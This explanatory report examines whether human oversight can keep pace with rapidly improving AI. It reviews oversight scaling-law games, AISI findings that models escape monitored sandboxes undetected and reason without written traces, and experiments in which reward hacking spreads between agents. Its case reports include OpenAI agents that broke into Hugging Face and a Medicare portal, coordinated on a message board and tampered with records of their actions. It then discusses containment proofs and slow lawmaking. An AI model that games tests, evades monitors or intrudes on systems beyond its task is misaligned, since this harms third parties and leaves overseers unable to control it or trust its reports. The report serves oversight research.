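That is encouraging, but the debaters' advantage was mainly that they had the text. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied gaps in general ability. They set up four games in which one language model tries to get past another that acts as its overseer, and had many pairs of models play them. They then gave each model Elo ratings, the scores that chess players use. Under the Elo formula,

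chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the opponent's rating in that game minus the overseer's. Equal players win half the time each. The overseer's chance is 24% at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

A gap in general ability does not produce the same gap in every game, so Engels and colleagues measured how much each side gained from being more capable overall. They used these results to predict how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability:

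| Game | What the overseer has to do | Which side gains more from greater ability | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side of an argument | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | Overseer | 9.4% |

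The debate figure is much higher than the rest, but a judge would score 50% by tossing a coin. Success generally falls further as the gap grows.

These predictions already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If four stages each work 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that several stages work best when the game favours the overseer, but a single stage is usually better when it favours the opponent.

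The exact percentages are a poor guide to real laboratories because the games are simple, the researchers told the models to deceive, and today's models are far more capable than the ones they tested. The finding that task design matters is more useful. In the debate and the wargame, stronger opponents did hardly any better than weaker ones, while more capable overseers did improve. Developers could look for forms of oversight with that property.

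Engels and colleagues also show why speed matters. If each round of oversight has the same chance of failing permanently, the chance that people remain in control shrinks with every round. With a 5% risk per round, that chance falls to 50% after about 13.5 rounds. That takes more than three years if a new generation of AI arrives every three months, but only about six months if one arrives every two weeks. A faster loop therefore makes people lose control sooner, even if oversight of each generation is as good as before.

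Later work has had more success limiting frequent, minor violations. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a group of weaker overseers supervised a stronger agent and automatically became stricter or more lenient depending on how many violations had occurred. With a target violation rate of 10%, the agent broke the rules 9.7% of the time in programming tasks and 10.9% in text-based games. A 10% rate may be tolerable for untidy code, but not for an agent's attempts to copy itself to computers outside the company. The method also assumes that overseers soon find out whether an action was harmful, and it suits long-run averages better than very rare catastrophes.

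Developers could also put much more AI labour into oversight research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models this as a race between capabilities and oversight. In one example, developers move a growing share of their AI workforce from improving capabilities to improving oversight, just fast enough to prevent a runaway. Capabilities still grow exponentially, but oversight grows only about as fast as their square root because oversight research quickly gets harder. If both start at 1, oversight has reached about 140 when capabilities reach 10,000, even though 99% of the workforce is then working on oversight.

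The example shows that preventing a runaway would not by itself keep AI under human control. The result depends on the assumed values, though, and nobody knows how much oversight a given level of capability requires. Economists have tried to estimate r for AI software, and a similar estimate for oversight research would be just as useful.

### Recent models are harder to monitor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

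The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and the more a model can do without writing, the less they can learn from that text.

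AISI also told models to try to leave a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from the least protected of the simulated environments and from a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The model also refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about one run in six. A newer model that AISI did not identify succeeded in 32% of its attempts.

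The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The newest models would do the most AI research, so a laboratory that automates its research may be relying on monitors where they work least well.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in groups. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues from real cases that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. Controlled experiments can show how this happens.

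*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on leading models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty automatic test, so no correct program could pass every test. Honest agents either submitted a correct program and accepted the failed test, or pointed out the fault. Cheating agents rigged their code to pass the faulty test, although their instructions forbade this.

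When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had passed also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating neighbours were not randomly assigned in later rounds, so this comparison could exaggerate the effect. Vaid got stronger evidence by controlling how many accepted cheats the record showed. Showing one instead of none raised cheating from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% for another.

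In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but this did not stop cheating from spreading. Of the agents who then saw the cheats in the record, 34% cheated too. The system failed to enforce the reviewer's decisions because the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it.

Warnings worked much better if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat, and 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

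The results have limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only one kind of task, and ran most of them on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating also didn't always last. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it. In another experiment, most of the effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so replacing agents regularly might help contain bad behaviour.

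People may have very little time to react when such behaviour spreads. Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents into a simulated mathematics conference, in an experiment that Vaid attributes to Paglieri and colleagues (2026). As Frontier describes it, one agent discovered how to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents noticed and complained, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. The contest had collapsed about half an hour after the discovery, before the organisers read the complaints.

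The agents managed the first two of the four steps that control requires. They noticed the problem and understood it well enough to propose a remedy, but according to Vaid they had no tools to stop it from spreading, and the people who could have acted weren't reading the complaints. More accurate monitoring would have made no difference. Someone had to read the complaints within minutes, or the organisers had to authorise software in advance to suspend the contest.

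### Whether a program can be proved safe

Checking a system before it runs would avoid this time pressure. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no general method for doing so can exist. Their proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program.

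Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. A system that allowed every harmless action and blocked every harmful one would need a procedure that could tell whether any program would harm people. No such procedure exists, because it would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. To find out whether a given program halts, someone could build a second program that runs the first in isolation and then does something harmful. The second program would cause harm only if the first one halted, so checking the second for harm would show whether the first halts.

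The proof is sound, but it is about a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program, and developers need to clear only the programs they want to run. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reply that developers could build AI systems from parts already proved to behave as required, and combine them only in ways that keep that behaviour proved. They also propose a filter that substitutes a safe output for any that a "judge" program rejects. The filter is only as good as the judge's definition of harm, and they accept that writing this definition is the main difficulty.

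Ordinary neural networks do a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so the halting problem does not apply to that calculation. In principle, a developer could test every possible input, but large networks have too many for this to be practical. Even a 300-bit input, about 40 characters, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that a gatekeeper can still admit only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are harmless. The Linux operating system already does this for small programs that users add to its core. Alfonseca and colleagues had rejected this approach for superintelligence, arguing that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. Their objection is about usefulness, and it leaves open how much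 useful work a restricted system could do.

Harmful programs that pass a simple test are also rare unless someone designs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% eventually did something forbidden. Running each program for 128 steps caught all of those. This result offers little reassurance about programs that a capable AI system writes to pass the test.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always correctly predicts what a program will do within a time limit must, in the worst case, work for about as long as the program could run. A faster checker has to make mistakes or leave some programs undecided. People can't do such checks at the speed of an automated laboratory, but they can decide in advance to have software refuse anything it can't prove safe.

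A strict gatekeeper may reject a larger share of safe programs as programs grow. In Pérez-Acle's tests on tiny model systems, a crude safety rule accepted 72% of the safe systems with three possible states but only 47% of those with five. Better rules would accept more, but any developer who adopts such a gatekeeper still gives up some safe and useful programs that a less careful rival can run. This is Vinge's old objection to rules strict enough to be safe.

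## Case reports: automated systems that outran the people in charge

Years before AI companies did, exchanges and brokers had to supervise software that acts faster than people. The records of two trading failures, in 2010 and 2012, and two incidents with OpenAI's agents in 2026 are detailed enough to show how long people took to notice each problem, understand it, decide what to do and enforce the decision. The delays ranged from minutes to months, and the longest had little to do with the software's speed.

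### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated together. They concluded that one trader's sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, triggered the plunge. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader left the selling to an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

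A rule that ties selling speed to trading volume can create a feedback loop. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises and the algorithm sells faster, even though nobody new wants to own the contracts.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Over the same minutes, investors cutting their holdings sold about 80,000 in all, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. Orders to buy SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, fell to a quarter of their morning level.

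At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the futures exchange, CME, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices steadied and began to rise. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51 and must have sold the other 40,000 or so contracts in those last few minutes, more than twice as fast as before the pause, yet prices went up. The pause worked because it gave buyers a moment to come back, even though it didn't remove the cause, which nobody had identified yet.

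It covered only the futures, however. At about 2:45 a second shortage of buyers began in individual shares, and some of them traded at absurd prices. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In June the SEC closed this gap by approving a rule, known as a circuit breaker, that stops trading in a share on every US market for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Regulators published their full findings on 30 September, months after approving the rule, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

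A pause helps when prices have fallen because buyers are briefly missing, but it will not bring prices back if they have fallen because of real bad news. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well in May but might be too short after a major news event.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US trading firm whose software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for this software. As Feldman explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician forgot to copy the code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. That server still had an old function that no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

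When the market opened on 1 August, the old function started running. The SEC found that over the next 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill just 212 customer orders. That is about 1,500 orders a second. Knight was left with several billion dollars' worth of shares it did not want and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

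According to IBTimes UK's *Knight Capital Fined for $460m NYSE Trading Glitch*, the SEC said Knight had ignored dozens of error messages before the losses began. Staff then searched for the cause while the software went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

Knight could have stopped the losses without knowing their cause. According to Finance Magnates, the SEC found that Knight had not connected the account to automatic limits on the firm's total exposure and had no adequate written procedures for staff in such an emergency. At the average rate of loss, a limit that stopped trading after two minutes would have kept the total to about $20 million.

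The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, and it paid a $12 million fine (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). US law already required trading firms to have safeguards against this kind of mistake, but the SEC didn't enforce the rule against Knight until 14 months after the losses.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to.

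OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across one another.

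Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what followed. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, and they spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests, roughly 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. They hoped Hugging Face held clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

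OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents start leaving each other messages on an internal software server and reach the internet. An internal team notices in late May. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the ExploitGym test and an earlier message board. They advise that the test need not stop. |
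| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the server. OpenAI repairs it, which also wipes the board, and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board, and more than 50 join within hours. |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face login details online and break in. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has attacked it. |
| 19 July | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own network starts an investigation. |
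| 20–21 July | OpenAI stops the test, links its agents to the attack and says so publicly. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible. |

More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon took part in it. One agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task. Another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. By the end, agents had run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data and code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models.

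OpenAI did not stop the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face had dropped sharply by the morning of 12 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the researchers could identify, and the attack had produced little of use to the remaining agents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company's monitoring used a language model to pick out important signals from routine activity, and that AI agents then reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

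The independent investigators did not examine OpenAI's response, so the account of what its staff knew comes mainly from the company. That account is unflattering and agrees with iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, whose sources said OpenAI noticed only after others had contained the threat and someone had alerted the FBI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge whether the wording encouraged them.

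Better detection alone would not have fixed either of two failures in this case. By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem and understood part of it, but they decided to let the test continue. The team that saw the message board in May also knew something important, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not understand what the agents' communication meant.

OpenAI says its current monitors, which read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI also says it used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring, so testing the monitors on the same incident probably overstates how well they would work against something new.

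OpenAI has changed its monitors and now requires staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. In Congress, two representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to slow down their systems.

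### The Medicare breach, June 2026

By then, an OpenAI agent had already broken into a government system, but nobody knew. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending during an internal run. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Within about an hour it had got in and taken both public and non-public data.

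Nobody stopped the agent. OpenAI later found no evidence that it had seen personal information or kept its access. The delay came afterwards, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that the government tabled in parliament:

| Who knew | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI only | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
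| OpenAI, with its email to the agency still unread | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Staff at the agency that runs the portal, but not the Prime Minister's office | 11 to 19 September | About 8 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs, then took four weeks to email the agency, Services Australia, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email in a daily check the next afternoon and spent several days confirming the weakness the agent had used. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing, twelve days after the email.

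The direct harm was small. The government closed the portal and moved the data, which ministers described as not particularly sensitive. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government's own procedures worked well for deliberate attacks but not for recognising a new kind of incident. To the people who opened it, the email about the first known case of an AI agent breaking into the Australian government's systems looked much like a routine report about a weak website. Officials were unsure whether this kind of incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early.

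The government ordered departments to check their outdated systems, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider making AI companies report such incidents within a set time. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that accepting it created no new duty and set no start date. Almost five months after the breach, an AI company in the same position could therefore still have waited four weeks to send its email.

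### Which delays were longest

| Event | Start to first effective measure | First known warning to that measure | What took longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | 13 minutes | Almost none, because the pause was automatic | Waiting for prices to meet the rule's condition |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | 45 minutes or more | Understanding the fault |
| Hugging Face | 12 days until OpenAI acted | About 8 weeks from the May sighting, 23 days from the June alert | Deciding to stop |
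| Medicare | 87 days until the agency began repairs | At least 33 days from OpenAI's internal record | Noticing, then telling the government |

The delay grew with the number of people and organisations between the warning and the response. In the Flash Crash, one exchange had the information and the power to act on it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the information, the agency had the portal, and ministers had the authority to respond.

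Delays of this length matter more when AI is improving quickly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they would grow about 1.7-fold in 87 days, the time that passed before repairs began in Canberra. In the accelerating loop that Chan and colleagues project, the ninth doubling of software efficiency takes about two weeks. At that pace, efficiency would double six times in 87 days, a 64-fold improvement.

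### Where automatic halts help

An automatic halt did better than people in the one case where it existed, and would almost certainly have done better at Knight. It could also have stopped the test that OpenAI's staff chose to continue on 27 June. Its main advantage is that nobody has to prove there is a danger before the system stops. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is similar, because anyone who wants to continue has to show that the alarm is false. Thirty minutes would have been quick enough at Hugging Face, where the break-in took days, but too slow at Knight, which lost about $300 million in its first thirty minutes.

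Monitoring produces false alarms. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one agent in a thousand. With 30,000 agents at work, it would raise 30 false alarms, and staff who spent half an hour on each would need 15 hours to clear them. Under that pressure, people may start to dismiss alarms, or raise the threshold until the monitor misses real problems.

A halt also needs a measurement to trigger it. Exchanges can track every price and brokers can count their positions, but no comparable number shows whether an agent is still doing its job. In the Medicare case, no alarm stopped the agent at either end, so a faster shutdown would not have helped.

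Stopping the agents also does not undo what they have done. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found credentials that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the internal server. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, rejected work also kept influencing other agents because they could still read it.

Finally, people decide when to restart. OpenAI effectively halted testing on 5 July, when it took the damaged server offline. It closed the route it knew about and resumed testing two days later, before anyone had worked out why the agents were communicating. The agents had a new message board the next day. In 2010, nobody had to understand the cause before the five-second trading pause ended, because buyers came back by themselves.

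### How far the comparison goes

Markets are unusually easy to stop. They close every evening, and exchanges can cancel trades that went wrong. US rules on falling share prices apply to every trader, so nobody gains by ignoring them. But a pause at one AI company would leave its competitors free to continue, and nobody can undo a discovery once other developers have learned of it.

All four events also ended, two of them without anyone in charge intervening. The Medicare agent finished with the portal, and many of the agents attacking Hugging Face reached the end of their runs. A company that gave its agents longer runs, or let them start new ones, could not count on them stopping on their own. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions, but Wijk and colleagues found that their stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, not to hide from people. A system that tried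 to hide from people could make the first step, noticing, take much longer.

Four cases cannot show how often people fail to keep up, because failures are more likely to be investigated and reported than successes. An on-call engineer stopping a malfunctioning test in June would not have led to a 91-page inquiry.

None of these systems was improving itself, which is the most important difference from an intelligence explosion, but the Hugging Face case included a small step towards self-improvement. OpenAI trained the model mainly responsible for the incident during the weeks in May and June when agents were already using the first message board and reaching the internet without permission. Nobody acted on the agents' behaviour in May, so it could become part of the next system. OpenAI later found that the training had rewarded some of the agents' probing for hidden files and weak points,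 which may have made the finished model more likely to do the same in July.

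## The record of laws and emergency measures: how fast institutions act

After learning of the Medicare breach, Australia's government took two months to accept recommendations that were not yet binding. New laws usually take much longer. The European Union, two US states and the White House have set terms for advanced AI in recent years, at very different speeds. In a few emergencies outside AI, institutions have acted within days or weeks.

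### Too early to know, too late to change

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge wrote that early in a technology's development, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

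*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Today the harms are plain, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

Collingridge thought that predicting the effects of a new technology was hopeless. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can find quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he recommended keeping several options open, so that nobody has to rely on a single technology. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that people who can't predict any harm can't tell how much flexibility is worth buying. He thinks people are seldom completely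 ignorant of a technology's effects. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could foresee its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car.

AI in 2026 resembles the electric car in that lawmakers don't have to guess whether the problem can happen, since agents have already broken into other organisations' systems. But lawmakers had decades with the car, while an intelligence explosion could leave them very little time between learning enough to act and losing the chance to act easily.

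Lawyers have a related idea, the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down, which leaves some problems under outdated rules and others under no real rules at all. Although the two ideas often appear together, faster lawmaking would not solve Collingridge's dilemma, because lawmakers would still not know what to put in the law. The pacing problem is about speed, and would remain even if they knew exactly what they wanted.

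*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that controlling a technology's risks has worked better when people understood how it causes harm, or when the risk came from the research itself rather than from later products. Control has worked worse for broad, loosely defined capabilities. Automated AI research has features of both groups, because it happens at a small number of companies but produces abilities about as broad as any technology's could be.

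### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use and put the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the member states agreed their negotiating position. A chatbot that can write code, essays and legal advice has no single intended use, so negotiators spent much of 2023 working out separate duties for general-purpose models. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal.

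Most of the duties started later still. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the dates:

| Part of the Act | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement powers of the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
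| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The deadlines were postponed mainly because the technical standards were not ready, so companies had no settled way to show that they complied. The Commission proposed the new dates on 19 November 2025. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

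That took about eight months, compared with 39 for the original Act. The EU can evidently legislate faster when a deadline is close and the main task is to change dates. Writing new duties for a technology that keeps changing is harder. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for an intelligence explosion, became enforceable more than five years after the first proposal.

### Two state laws and a voluntary accord

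California moved faster. A state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the governor signed it about nine months later, on 29 September. The whole effort took longer, since he had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025.

The California and New York laws both require large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Kwon and Casper (2026) compare the two laws in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to register with the state, and California protects certain employees who report dangers.

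In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked a mandatory federal safety review from the Biden years. It introduced a voluntary replacement on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Companies can now submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before public release.

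On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The vice president praised it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December:

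- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The deadlines are close, but they are mostly for starting work. Stan points out that the commitments set no date for finishing the audits. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet its commitment and have no audit results for a year.

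Voluntary measures are quick because they need no legislative vote or agreement on penalties. For the same reasons, a company can ignore them and a president can drop them. The Biden-era review was mandatory, but it rested on an executive order and lasted only until the next president's first day in office.

### Whether the rules cover AI used inside the company

The software loop runs on models that a company uses for its own research, often before customers see them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A rule that applies only at release would miss much of what matters in an intelligence explosion.

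| Measure | Does it cover internal use? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably in some cases, but lawyers have not settled the question | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
| SB 53 | Yes | Regulators can't independently check what companies report |
| RAISE Act | Yes, with a link to New York | The same as in California |
| White House accord | The deadlines do not mention it separately | The companies can ignore it without penalty |

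The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use in the Union", but exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a company using AI to develop commercial models should not qualify for the exemption. Pistillo thinks the Act can reasonably be read to cover internal systems but calls the question open, partly because it is unclear what "in the Union" means. The Act might cover a model that staff in a Paris office can use, but not one that only staff in California use.

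The two state laws are clearer. They require developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. Developers must also review these assessments before using a new model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively".

Each company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper describe a model that passes an assessment in January and then receives new training and new tools every day in February. By March it could be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to report. The next quarterly summary might mention this, but regulators would get only the company's description, without the test data.

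The accord's wording fits internal agents well. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face's and Medicare's systems in this way during internal runs. Whether the controls will cover such runs depends on how each company writes its own standards.

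Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. A company could therefore comply with both state laws without telling regulators how much faster its research has become.

### A market panic, a virus and the ozone layer

Institutions can act much faster than this. As investors panicked about Covid-19, the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates by half a percentage point on 3 March 2020, outside its normal schedule. On Sunday 15 March it cut them almost to zero and promised to buy at least $700 billion of bonds. Eight days later it removed the limit on those purchases. The European Central Bank announced a €750 billion bond-buying programme late on 18 March.

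Drug regulators were also quick that year. Pfizer and BioNTech asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for emergency authorisation of their vaccine on 20 November and received it 21 days later. A standard review takes about ten months. Developing and testing the vaccine had taken most of the year, since researchers had to wait for enough people in the trial to catch the disease. The authorisation came 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

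The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members can jointly decide, by vote if necessary, to tighten the limits on chemicals already on its list. The new limits then bind every member without each country having to ratify them, which treaty changes normally require.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the members replaced a planned 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals with a complete phase-out by 2000. This decision did not require ratification and took effect in March 1991. At the same meeting, they also added new chemicals to the list, but that change required ratification and took effect 17 months later, in August 1992.

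### What made them fast

In all three cases, the first measures could begin without a new law because someone already had the legal power to act. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending power dates from the 1930s, and Congress gave the FDA its modern emergency powers over medicines in 2004.

People had also agreed in advance on what to measure. In June 2020 the FDA told vaccine developers that it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, and Pfizer's, at about 95%, clearly met that standard. In October the FDA also asked for a median of two months of safety data after vaccination. Under the Montreal Protocol, each chemical has a score for how much ozone it destroys, and expert panels review the evidence at least every four years.

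Prepared plans helped as well. In March 2020, the Federal Reserve revived several lending programmes from the 2008 financial crisis. Governments had paid for factories to make vaccine doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so deliveries could start within days of the authorisation.

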